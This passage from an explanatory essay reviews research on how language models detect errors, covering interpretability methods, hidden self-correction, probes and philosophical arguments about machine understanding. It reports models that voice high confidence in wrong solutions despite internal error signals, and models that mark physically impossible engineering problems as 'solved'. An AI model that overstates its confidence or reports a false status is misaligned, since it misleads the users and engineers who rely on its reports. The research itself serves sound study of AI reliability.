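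Models can now do much of this recomputation themselves. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, quotes results from TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished physics problems. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra, which could search the literature and write scripts, got 98% of the final answers right at an average cost of less than three dollars per problem. These problems had definite answers, though, and no script could have settled whether the simulations in the mass–metallicity paper were close enough to be called a match.

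Settling disputes of that kind requires someone who knows the field. Castillo-Ramirez personally confirmed all five reported mistakes in mathematics papers before writing about them. Handmer announced 872 errors and left much of the checking to others. Durrett complains that experts are now spending their time correcting the AI. If each report took an hour to check, one astrophysicist would need about 22 working weeks to check all 872.

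Authors can often check a reported error in their paper fastest because they know what they did and why, but they also have a reason to defend their work. A reported error can be real even if no correction has been published. Castillo-Ramirez notes that mathematicians rarely correct mistakes publicly, and that specialists often share knowledge of them only informally. A model could therefore report an error that every expert in the field already knows about but nobody has publicly corrected.

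## What happens inside a model when it detects an error?

A model can flag a real error but give a false reason, so its explanation is weak evidence of how it found the error. Researchers can also examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. This requires access to the model's internals, so most such studies use open models, which are smaller than the leading commercial ones.

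### Probes, patching and steering

A transformer keeps a list of activations for each token, and every layer updates them. Layers contain attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. A head's attention scores show how much it draws on each of those tokens. For example, a head processing the second "16" in a text might draw mostly on the first "16".

Researchers use three main methods to study activations:

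- A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something from the activations, such as whether an answer is right. Its success shows that the activations contain the information, but the model itself may not use it.
- Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. Suppose a model calls one solution valid and a faulty copy invalid. If copying one head's activations from the second run into the first changes the verdict, that head can influence it.
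- Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a vector, to the activations while the model writes. Researchers then see how its behaviour changes.

The usual score for a probe is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

### Consistency heads

Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, studied how four small open models check a sum. They used eight templates, each a short word problem whose solution adds two one-digit numbers and repeats the result in a final sentence. A correct solution reads "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." They changed the result, the final answer or both to a wrong number such as 16. The model then had to call the solution valid or invalid without writing out any steps.

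A model got credit only if it judged both the faulty solution and the sound version correctly, so a model that always answered "valid" would score zero.

| Model | Wrong result only | Wrong final answer only | Same wrong number in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 59.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 98.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini-3.8B | 89.5% | 89.4% | 41.0% |

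All four models were bad at catching errors when the same wrong number appeared twice, and the model that was best at catching a single wrong number did worst. Yet when asked to complete the equations themselves, the models were right every time.

To find out why, the researchers looked for a circuit, a small set of connections inside the network that reproduces the model's verdicts. They estimated each connection's influence with a faster approximation of activation patching, then added connections, starting with the most influential, until the set reproduced the verdicts almost exactly. This took fewer than 0.1% of the connections. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, 53 connections accounted for the detection of wrong final answers in all eight templates.

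Several of these connections involve what Bertolazzi and colleagues call consistency heads, which respond to whether the digits of two numbers match. Qwen-2.5-1.5B splits 13 into two tokens, 1 and 3. If the text gives 16 in one place and 13 in the other, a head in layer 12 strongly links the two 1s but not the 6 and the 3. If both numbers are 13, or both are 16, it links both pairs of digits. The head therefore responds to an error that appears in both places much as it does to a correct solution.

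The researchers then patched six consistency heads in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, replacing their attention scores as the model read a solution that contained the same error twice. The replacement scores came from a solution with only one wrong number. The model caught many more of the repeated errors, which suggests that the heads influence its judgment. But the researchers also multiplied the copied scores by about three, so the experiment may exaggerate how much the heads normally matter.

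The models were therefore relying mainly on a consistency check. Such a check would also have missed the error in the black plastic paper, because the paper's wording agreed with the wrong reference dose.

### The validation gap

The models can add 5 and 8, yet they don't notice that 16 is wrong. Bertolazzi and colleagues trained probes to read the correct sum from the activations at each layer. In three of the models, the probes succeeded only in the higher layers, whereas the consistency heads are in the lower and middle ones. These heads finish their comparison before the model has computed the sum, and an earlier layer can't use a later layer's result within one pass. The researchers call this separation between checking and computing the validation gap.

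Phi-3 was the exception. Probes could read the correct sum from its middle layers, and it also caught the most repeated errors. One model is little evidence, but the explanation predicts this result.

For a more direct test, the researchers closed the gap artificially. They took Qwen-2.5-1.5B's activations from layer 22, where the correct sum is readable, and added them to layer 1 at the next digit. Accuracy on repeated errors rose from 12% to about 93%, with little loss on solutions with only one wrong number. Similar changes also greatly improved Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3.

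If the model writes out "5 + 8 = 13" before giving its verdict, the effect should be similar, because the lower layers can then compare its 13 with the printed 16. Re-derivation would then end in a consistency check between the two results.

In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) found a mechanism that a model uses to check its own answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a game in which players use arithmetic to combine given numbers and reach a target. Given the numbers 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, the model writes out attempts such as 40 + 14 − 20 = 34, marks each failure "not 28", and stops when it reaches 40 × 14 / 20 = 28.

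When an attempt succeeded, 33 of the model's 576 attention heads gave at least 10% of their attention to the target in the prompt. Disabling as few as three of them stopped the model from recognising correct solutions. A general reasoning model with 14 billion parameters had similar components.

In Countdown, the model works out each result in writing, and the heads make only the final comparison. The researchers chose the game partly because the prompt states the target number. A reader checking a study's design usually has no such number, unlike a reader checking a company's accounts, who can compare against a printed total.

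Bertolazzi and colleagues built their circuits only from solutions that the models judged correctly. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) points out that an explanation of how a model succeeds at a task doesn't necessarily explain its errors. Consistency heads explain how the models catch mismatches, but when the models miss an error, other components may contribute to the failure.

### A wrong chain of thought and a right answer

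Reasoning models can write out a calculation again, which gives them another chance to recover from an error. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*. For each problem, they had GPT-5 write a partial solution that ended in an arithmetic mistake. They then put this text at the start of a model's chain of thought and let the model continue.

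In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four, and sells the remaining nine for $2 each, earning $18. The inserted text contained the error 3 + 4 = 6. Continuing from that text, a model called R1-32B subtracted 6 from 16 and calculated that Janet earned $20. But in its final answer, after the chain of thought, it gave the correct $18.

Language models sometimes leave a mistake uncorrected in their chain of thought but still give the right final answer. Phan and colleagues call this hidden self-correction, and think it shows that the models detect errors without mentioning them. Three models trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 did this on between 55% and 78% of the GSM8K problems, and corrected the mistake in the chain of thought on fewer than 6%. Another reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, corrected the mistake in the chain of thought on 42.7% of the problems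 and only in the final answer on 20.1%.

They also tested other explanations. The table shows how often each model ended with wrong reasoning but a right final answer.

| Condition | R1-8B | R1-14B | R1-32B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 55.1% | 77.4% | 74.0% | 20.1% |
| Rewritten problems | 68.5% | 71.2% | 71.6% | 48.7% |
| Question removed | 41.4% | 62.0% | 66.8% | 12.1% |
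| Answer begins "Based on my thinking above" | 31.6% | 55.3% | 62.6% | 12.2% |
| Reasoning ends right after the mistake | 67.3% | 77.6% | 80.1% | 80.5% |

GSM8K is public, so the models might have memorised its answers. In a test of this, GPT-5 rewrote the problems with new numbers, names and settings. For example, a problem about Janet's ducks became one about Carlos's orange orchard. The models recovered about as often on the rewritten problems as on the originals, or more often, so memorised answers can't explain the results.

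### Did the models detect the mistake or just redo the sum?

The controls for re-solving the problem are weaker. Removing the question was meant to make the model rely on the faulty reasoning, but that reasoning still contained the numbers needed to solve the problem. In the published example, R1-32B writes in its final answer that 3 + 4 = 7, that 16 − 7 = 9, and that nine eggs at $2 each bring in $18. It never mentions the mistake, which is the only sense in which the correction is hidden.

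Making the answer begin with "Based on my thinking above" doesn't prevent the model from re-solving the problem either. In the example, R1-32B wrote that phrase and then did the same correct calculation. On the original GSM8K problems, all four models recovered most often when the reasoning ended right after the mistake. Re-solving would explain this, because stopping there left the model fewer faulty steps to copy.

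These models may work through the sum again in their final answer whether or not the reasoning contains a mistake. If so, they would replace a wrong number without detecting that it was wrong. The results show that the models can recalculate an answer despite faulty reasoning, but not that an error prompts them to do so.

A better test would change one of the numbers in the inserted reasoning as well as the arithmetic. Suppose the question still says that Janet bakes with four eggs, but the inserted reasoning says five and adds 3 + 5 = 9. The final answer would then indicate what the model had done:

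| Final answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| $14 | It accepted the wrong sum |
| $16 | It corrected the sum but kept the five eggs |
| $18 | It returned to the numbers in the question |

### The critique vector

Phan and colleagues also looked for hidden self-correction in the activations. Using 1,000 GSM8K training problems, they compared correct final answers that followed faulty reasoning with correct final answers that followed sound reasoning. They subtracted the average activations of the sound-reasoning group from those of the faulty-reasoning group and called the difference the critique vector.

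One way to interpret the vector is to calculate which tokens it makes more likely. For Qwen3-4B, these included "wrongly" and "Nope". For R1-32B, they included "Wait" and the Chinese for "but actually".

Steering with the vector changed how well the models handled mistakes. On GSM8K problems with an inserted mistake, Qwen3-4B was right 77% of the time without steering. Adding the vector raised this to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered it to just above 50%.

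The effect on finding the first wrong step was smaller. On ProcessBench, adding the vector raised the four models' F1 scores by 2.1 to 2.4 points, and subtracting it lowered them by 1.8 to 4.9. On BIG-Bench Mistake, adding it raised F1 by 1.2 to 7.5 points. For comparison, the researchers also steered with the model's input vector for the word "wrong", and this had no consistent effect.

The vector may encode a general tendency to judge solutions wrong, which would explain why adding it sometimes led Qwen3-4B to reject sound ones. But if that were its only effect, F1 would not have risen for all four models, because rejecting sound solutions lowers F1.

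The vector might instead represent disagreement with earlier text. When a model recovers, its final answer contradicts its reasoning, while an ordinary final answer agrees with it. To rule out a simple reaction to faulty reasoning, the researchers used only runs with inserted mistakes and trained probes to distinguish those in which the model recovered from those in which it didn't. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.99 on GSM8K.

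But these activations came from the final answers, which contained correct sums in one group and wrong sums in the other, so the probes may have detected that difference in the text. Testing activations from just before the final answer would show whether the model had detected the mistake before it redid the sum.

### Why natural errors rarely disappear

When Phan and colleagues inserted no mistakes, hidden self-correction was rare. On GSM8K and MATH-500, at most 1.9% of problems ended with wrong reasoning and a right answer. This figure is low partly because the reasoning was usually right, so a fairer comparison counts only the problems with wrong reasoning. R1-8B's reasoning was wrong on 17.5% of GSM8K problems, and it still reached the right answer on 1.9% of all problems, so it recovered in about 11% of the cases where its reasoning was wrong. Across all four models and both datasets,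 this recovery rate ranged from 0% to 11%, still far below the R1 models' rates for inserted mistakes.

Phan and colleagues conclude that the models don't use their critique ability unless errors are inserted. A simpler explanation is that the models correct inserted errors by re-solving the step. They can easily add 3 and 4, so they fix an inserted "3 + 4 = 6" by doing the sum again. Their own errors tend to occur where they find a problem difficult or misread it, and a second attempt often repeats them. Recovery from inserted errors therefore doesn't reliably show how often models correct their own.

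This may also be why the critique vector helped so little with ordinary problems. For R1-32B, it raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 63.3% to 66.7%, which is one more correct answer out of 30.

### What do probes detect?

Activations can also indicate whether a model's solution is likely to be right. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes on six open reasoning models with up to 70 billion parameters to predict whether each intermediate answer in a chain of thought was correct. The best probes had an AUROC above 0.9 on mathematics. Stopping a model once a probe rated its answer as very likely correct cut token use by up to 24% without lowering accuracy, so the models often kept reasoning after reaching a right answer.

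The probes could predict whether an answer would be correct before the model wrote it. For R1-8B on a set of competition problems, their accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a stretch of reasoning and peaked at 79%. Probes trained on mathematics did worse on logic puzzles, which suggests they hadn't learned a general sign of error.

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) claims that models detect their errors internally but still express confidence in their wrong solutions. A probe on Qwen2.5-3B predicted with an AUROC of 0.95 whether a solution would fail. Asked to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, the model averaged 4.55 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones.

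Using only the first step, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that read only the text of that step. Yuan and colleagues interpret this as evidence of early error awareness. But if the first step contains no error, there is nothing yet to detect, and the probe may instead have detected that the problem was hard.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested whether activations predict errors only because they reflect a question's difficulty, using models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly. Early in the reasoning, activations added little to predictions of whether an answer was right once the researcher accounted for difficulty. But they could help distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, so difficulty wasn't the whole explanation.

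Yuan and colleagues made a similar comparison by having models solve 50 problems five times each. In four ordinary models, the probes gave wrong solutions a higher average error score than right solutions to the same problems, though the difference was very small in one model. In a reasoning model, right solutions had the higher average score, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Each model produced both right and wrong solutions for only 13 to 24 problems, so these results are uncertain.

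Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the signal it detects. When Yuan and colleagues tried removing the direction associated with failure from the activations, accuracy rose by at most four percentage points. Copying in activations from correct solutions often made the output incoherent. They conclude that the signal reflects how well the reasoning is going but doesn't control it. The critique vector had clearer effects on behaviour, perhaps because it came from answers in which the model was redoing a sum.

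### Recognising a wrong fact

On factual questions, an internal signal seems to affect whether a model reports its own errors. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B trivia questions, then showed it its answers and asked whether they were correct. The model rejected only 32% of its wrong answers and 2% of its right ones.

The researchers found a signal at the line break just after the answer. A probe on that signal predicted, with an AUROC of 0.96, which wrong answers the model would reject. The best combination of the model's stated confidence and other outward signs reached 0.72. After the researchers disrupted the information about the answer, patching the signal back in restored error detection.

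Kumaran and colleagues compare the model to a person who can't recall a name but can tell that a suggested one is wrong. The model had no steps to trace, so this kind of detection is closer to retrieval than to re-derivation. The signal also predicted which wrong answers the model could correct, but only weakly (AUROC 0.61).

Probes are worse at detecting errors that a model makes consistently. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models factual questions and counted an error as self-consistent if 15 further samples all gave the same wrong answer. The probes' AUROC was 0.06 to 0.18 lower on these errors than on inconsistent ones. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, it fell from 0.92 to 0.79.

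The likely reason is that when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its activations resemble those behind a right answer. Adding a probe on a second model's activations raised the score to 0.87. The second model helped because models often have different misconceptions. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues also found that inconsistent errors became rarer as models grew, but self-consistent ones did not. They tested only factual questions, but a model that always misapplies a formula could cause the same difficulty in multi-step work.

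### Reading errors from the computation itself

Most probes look at activations at one point in the network. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, instead examined how information moved through Llama-3.1-8B as it wrote each step:

1. They replaced part of every layer with a component that performs nearly the same computation using features people can interpret, such as one associated with multiplication.
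2. For each reasoning step, they built an attribution graph, which maps how the input tokens and active features influence one another and the output.
3. They summarised each graph with measures such as how many features were active and how densely they were connected.
4. They trained a classifier to predict from these measures whether the step was correct.

The table compares its AUROC with that of an ordinary linear probe and of the best alternative method on each task.

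| Task | Computational graph | Linear probe | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| True-or-false logic | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| GSM8K | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

The linear probes in Zhao and colleagues' study did barely better than guessing, whereas many of those in the other studies did well. The other studies used probes to predict whether an answer or a whole solution was right, not whether each step was. Locating an error may therefore be harder for probes than detecting one, as it is for models that read the text. The comparison is only suggestive, because the data also differed and errors were rare in Zhao and colleagues' study.

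The new method was still far from a practical checker. When it caught 95% of faulty steps, it also wrongly flagged 37% of sound steps in arithmetic and 80% in GSM8K. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored only 0.57 on GSM8K, which suggests that errors leave different patterns in different tasks. Building the graphs also takes too much computation for routine use.

The method's advantage is that it can show what went wrong. In the expression 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied by 7 too soon. The graph showed an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers switched that feature off and reran the step, the model added the second 7 first and reached the correct answer, 147. They fixed another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak.

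These examples show that the features contributed to the errors, but it was the classifier that detected them. The model had multiplied too soon and continued. Repairing errors reliably is much harder than repairing a chosen arithmetic error. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) compares four methods of this general kind and reports that they could not correct a model's errors in a safety-critical task, despite nearly perfect internal information.

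### Do these findings apply to larger models?

The same tools can work on much larger models. Anthropic used attribution graphs and related methods to investigate the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026. But the detailed accounts of error detection come from studies of small models, and how a small model checks a single sum of two digits is weak evidence of how a leading model checks a paper.

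In a larger model, the validation gap could appear only with longer calculations. If the model finished 5 + 8 in an early layer, later layers could compare the result with the printed 16. This seems plausible for models such as GPT-6 Astra, which can solve difficult problems without writing out their reasoning.

Astra's reported looped design could also narrow the gap, because it feeds later activations back through the same layers, much as Bertolazzi and colleagues did by hand. This makes such a check possible, but a model may not learn to use it.

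Testers could look for signs that a model relies on consistency checks without access to its activations. They could write solutions with increasingly long calculations and make two versions of each. In one version, the wrong result would conflict with the final answer, and in the other, both would contain the same error. If a model that had to answer immediately caught the conflicts but missed the repeated errors, it would probably be relying on consistency checks.

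Such a test would still cover only errors in calculation. Most of these activation studies used mathematics, logic or factual questions. In the hospital example from the first section, every printed number was right, so a mechanism that compares digits would find nothing wrong. To find the error, a model would have to represent how patients' fitness affected both the choice of treatment and survival, and these experiments don't show whether any model does that when it checks a study.

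## What would error detection show about understanding?

If a model worked out how fitness affected both treatment and survival, and rejected the hospital's conclusion for that reason, many people would say it understood the mistake. Others would say that nothing a computer writes could show that. They disagree partly because they mean different things by understanding.

### What philosophers mean by understanding

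Understanding involves more than knowing separate facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), a person can know that it is raining just by looking, without knowing why it is raining or when it will stop. To understand an event, people usually connect it with others. For example, they might link a spilled coffee to the knee that knocked the table.

Philosophers disagree about where these connections lie. Some think they hold between statements, as when one follows from another. Grimm (2014) argues in *Understanding as knowledge of causes* that we primarily grasp causal relationships in the world, not propositions about them. The difference matters little for a mathematical proof but more for the hospital's report. A reader can see that the conclusion doesn't follow from the figures without knowing anything about surgery, but seeing why the comparison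 fails requires knowing how surgeons choose their patients.

In *Understanding Why* (2016), Alison Hills describes understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why a claim is true can follow an explanation of it, explain it in their own words, and draw the right conclusion from the reasons, even when the details change. In the drug trial from the second section, someone who understands why 204 patients remained can work out how many would have remained if the dropout rate had been different. A checker needs the same ability to judge whether the number is right.

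If understanding is a set of abilities, behaviour is good evidence of it. Two thought experiments suggest that behaviour can't settle the question.

In John Searle's 1980 thought experiment, the Chinese room, a person who knows no Chinese has a book of rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions, and the person follows the rules to produce answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle argued that the person understands no Chinese, and that a computer running a program is in the same position. A common reply is that the whole system understands Chinese, even though the person inside doesn't.

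In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of up to an hour and looks up each of its replies. He argued that two systems could behave identically in every possible situation and still differ in intelligence, because they process information differently. *Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine's use of language, rather than its inner process, shows that it isn't intelligent.

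If Searle is right, running a program is never enough for understanding, so it wouldn't matter whether a model recognised an error or worked it out. Under Block's argument, some programs may be intelligent, but researchers would have to study how programs reach their answers to find out which ones are.

### The argument from detection

An argument that a model understands what it checks might run as follows:

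1. Anyone who understands a piece of reasoning can tell when a step in it fails.
2. The model can tell when steps fail, even in texts it has never seen.
3. The best explanation is that it grasps how the steps depend on one another.
4. The model therefore understands the reasoning.

The first premise gives the conclusion little support. Everyone with flu may have a fever, but a fever doesn't prove flu, because other illnesses cause fevers too. Likewise, detecting errors is evidence of understanding only if nothing else explains it equally well, so the argument depends mainly on the claim that understanding is the best explanation.

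Models can detect some kinds of error in new texts. Claude Opus 5.5 found nearly all the standard flaws planted in recent clinical trials, but other current models missed many field-specific flaws.

Retrieval is often a simpler explanation for error detection than understanding. A model that has read many warnings about p-values can reject the sentence "there is a 1.6% chance that the drug does not work" without understanding how a p-value depends on the data.

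This weakens the argument but doesn't show that the model lacks understanding. An experienced statistician also recognises the mistake at a glance. If asked, the statistician could explain what the 1.6% measures, and that calculating the chance that the drug works also requires an estimate of how plausible that was before the trial. A model that could explain this much about an unfamiliar example would provide better evidence of understanding than one that only flagged the sentence.

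Re-derivation supports the argument more strongly. In the two versions of the drug trial, the same sentence is right at one dropout rate and wrong at the other. If a model judges both versions correctly, and does equally well on hundreds of similar pairs with new numbers, then its judgments depend on the premises as they should.

In principle, Block's machine could pass this test too, but no real system could store all the answers. A report with ten three-digit numbers has 900^10 possible versions, or about 3.5 × 10^29. Success on randomly chosen numbers therefore rules out a complete lookup table, though the model could still be using shortcuts that work for most numbers.

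Even perfect re-derivation may not show understanding. Lean checks every step of a proof, but few people would say it understands the mathematics. It can't explain the idea behind a proof to a student or detect that a theorem, as written, isn't what the mathematician meant.

A model's error reports are better evidence of understanding if the model can also do some of the things Hills describes. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol came closer to this when it found the mistake in Castillo-Ramirez's proof and also judged that the theorem still seemed to hold.

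### The argument from failure

A similar argument leads to the opposite conclusion:

1. Anyone who understands a piece of reasoning can tell when a step in it fails.
2. The model can produce correct reasoning of a certain kind but can't tell when such reasoning contains an error.
3. The model therefore doesn't understand that kind of reasoning.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them. Llama3.1-405B seems to fit the argument, because it solved nearly all the problems in a grade-school set but located only half of the errors in students' solutions to such problems.

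West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, tested whether this gap between producing and judging is typical of models. They proposed that models learn to produce expert-like text without needing to understand it, whereas people usually need to understand a subject before they can write about it like an expert. If so, a person who writes as well as a model should judge such writing better than the model does.

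GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did 13 sets of language tasks, including summaries, dialogue and common-sense questions. The models first wrote answers and then, in a separate test, chose the correct answer from several options. On 10 of the 13 sets, at least one model beat people at writing answers but did worse than people at choosing them. Both models did so on seven sets.

The gap between models and people grew when the wrong options were harder to spot. GPT-4 always chose the right summary of a news article when the alternatives were obviously wrong, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People remained accurate in both cases. In another experiment, the models often gave wrong answers to questions about text they had just written.

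These results show that writing an acceptable answer is weak evidence that a model can judge other answers. They are less conclusive about how people compare. The human-written answers came from existing datasets, and different people chose between answers, so the study didn't test whether the same person could both write and judge. West and colleagues also assumed, but didn't test, that people can answer questions about their own writing almost perfectly. Checking can also be harder than writing, because a writer can leave out a confusing detail, but a checker may have to decide whether someone else described it correctly.

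### Potemkin understanding

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that an exam includes only a few of the possible questions about a concept. This is enough to test people because they misunderstand concepts in a limited number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will keep making that mistake, and a good question will reveal it.

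Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions a keystone if only people who understand a concept can answer them all correctly. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers the keystone questions correctly but misunderstands the concept. If models can do this, an exam designed for people isn't a valid test of a model's understanding.

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, using a definition of each concept as the keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the time when producing an example and 40% of the time when editing one. They also misclassified about 28% of the examples they were shown. The paper reports this as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate so that guessing scores 1.

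In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that an ABAB poem rhymes its first line with its third and its second with its fourth. It then completed a poem by matching "out" with "soft". When asked whether those words rhyme, it correctly answered no.

Two other experiments tested whether models were consistent with themselves. In one, a model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later judged which it was. In the other, it wrote questions related to one it had answered correctly, answered them, and graded the answers. Some of these answers were deliberately wrong. The table shows how often the model's verdict differed from the expected one, without the doubling used in the paper.

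| Model | Judging its own examples | Grading its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 23% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2% | 25% |
| o3-mini | 2% | 33% |

The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, rarely contradicted themselves about their own examples but often did when grading answers. The grading results are harder to interpret because some of the questions took several steps to answer. One asked how two people are related if the father of one and the mother of the other had grandfathers who were brothers. Claude correctly answered that they would be third cousins but then graded the answer as wrong.

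Mancoridis and colleagues count the grader's rejection as a misunderstanding, because a grader who understood cousins would have accepted the answer. But the grader had to follow the family tree through three generations, and even a person who understands cousins could make one slip along the way and reach the wrong verdict.

A definition is also a weak keystone, since students can recite definitions they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore added classification questions to the keystone, and performance on further questions improved only modestly. Their standard was strict, however, because the model had to answer ten more questions correctly. A model with an independent 90% chance of getting each one right would pass only 35% of the time. The researchers judged from examples that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make the models' mistakes, but they didn't test people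 on the same tasks.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) draws a different conclusion from the rhyming example. GPT-4o could explain the rhyme scheme and recognise its own mistake, so it had some of the relevant abilities but lacked a reliable connection between them.

*The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding (2026)* takes the stricter view. It reports that models can score highly and still be inconsistent about how concepts relate to one another, and concludes that they lack an important part of human-like understanding. The two positions overlap on much of the evidence but differ on whether abilities that don't work together count as partial understanding.

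### People miss errors too

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know Noah took them. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* describes the original experiments, in which Erickson and Mattson warned participants that some questions might be unanswerable. Participants still gave the expected wrong answer 52.3% of the time, despite knowing the story. When the researchers moved "Moses" to the start of a statement and asked whether the statement was true or false, participants missed the error 26.5% of the time.

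*Bilinguals are better than monolinguals in detecting manipulative discourse* explains that readers often settle for a "good enough" interpretation instead of working out everything a sentence says. Similarly, most people at first accept the sentence "More people have been to Russia than I have" and are then surprised that they can't say what it means.

Detecting the Moses error takes one remembered fact. Errors that must be traced through several steps are harder to detect, and peer reviewers miss most of the serious flaws planted in papers, as described earlier. Liu, Brandsma and Schreder multiplied 7,000 by 60 incorrectly in the black plastic paper, and nobody concluded that they didn't understand multiplication.

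The first premise in both arguments, that everyone who understands something notices every error in it, is too strong, because it implies that hardly anyone understands anything. A more plausible version is that people who understand a piece of reasoning can usually tell when a step fails if they have enough time and are paying attention to that step. With this version, the argument from failure applies to a model only if the model had a fair chance to find the error.

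People see the Moses error as soon as someone points it out, and GPT-4o likewise recognised that its words didn't rhyme as soon as someone asked. It is stranger that GPT-4o made the mistake while trying to write a rhyme, when a person would be paying attention to the sounds. This suggests that its abilities are organised differently from a person's, but not that it has no grasp of rhyme.

### Competence and performance

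Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, how well someone uses it on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)* points out that one success doesn't prove a capacity and one failure doesn't disprove it. A model may fail because of the wording of the prompt or the required format. Comparisons with people can also be unfair, for instance if people get instructions and practice trials but models don't.

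Yang and Wang (2026) experimentally separated calculation from the rejection of impossible problems in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*. They gave 12 models problems about steel beams and spinning disks. Some were physically impossible because the stated load would collapse the beam or the stated speed would burst the disk. A model could return its answers with the status "solved" or state that it couldn't solve the problem.

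Claude Opus 5 rejected only one of 20 problems about impossible beams, and some of the beams it accepted were carrying 30% more than the load at which they would collapse. Yet it solved all 20 problems about possible beams, and it calculated the collapse load precisely when asked for it separately.

The researchers then asked only whether the load or speed was possible, using 40 new beams and 40 new disks, half of them impossible. Opus 5 rejected every impossible design and accepted every possible one. Gemini 3.8 Flash did equally well on the beams. Both models had accepted some of the same impossible designs when asked for a full answer.

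Many of the original answers also showed that the model had detected the problem. Opus 5, the older Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted impossible designs in 74 answers, and 27 included a statement that the load or speed was over the limit or numbers that showed it. In another 29, the model changed the problem in a way that could make it solvable, for example by assuming a stronger beam. The remaining 18 gave no sign that the model had checked the limit.

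For a beam, three of the four requested quantities still had valid values after the collapse, which may be why the models chose "solved". But software that relied on this wrong status would have let an impossible design through. Newer models did much better. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs they received in the main tests and raised no false alarms.

Opus 5's failures don't show that it couldn't tell when a beam would collapse. But the direct question identified what to check, and people expect someone who understands a subject to notice problems without such a hint. Clients would soon stop trusting an engineer who approved 19 out of 20 impossible beams, even one who could explain afterwards why each would collapse.

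### Should internal mechanisms decide?

If behaviour alone can't distinguish understanding from imitation, evidence about how a model works internally might help. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS (2026)* treats a system's output as only part of the evidence, because very different systems can produce the same output.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, propose three kinds of understanding that researchers could look for in a model's activations and connections:

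| Kind | What the model has learned | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | To represent different descriptions of one thing in the same way | Claude 3 Sonnet represents the Golden Gate Bridge similarly across languages and images |
| State of the world | How things are connected, and how they change | A model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello keeps track of the board |
| Principled | A general rule that connects many facts | A small model learned a method for modular addition |

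Modular addition starts again from zero at a fixed number, like a clock. In the experiment, that number was 113, so 55 + 71 gave 13 instead of 126. The model first memorised its training examples and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it began to solve the new ones too.

Researchers found that the model had learned to represent each number as an angle on a circle. It added two numbers by adding their angles, and the total returned to zero after a full turn. One circle couldn't clearly separate neighbouring answers such as 13 and 14, so the model combined five circles turning at different speeds.

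A model with such a method could also reject 55 + 71 = 14 without having seen the sum before, provided it compared its own result with the printed one. But three of the four small models with consistency heads described in the last section didn't do this, because although they could add two numbers, they worked out the sum too late to use it in their check.

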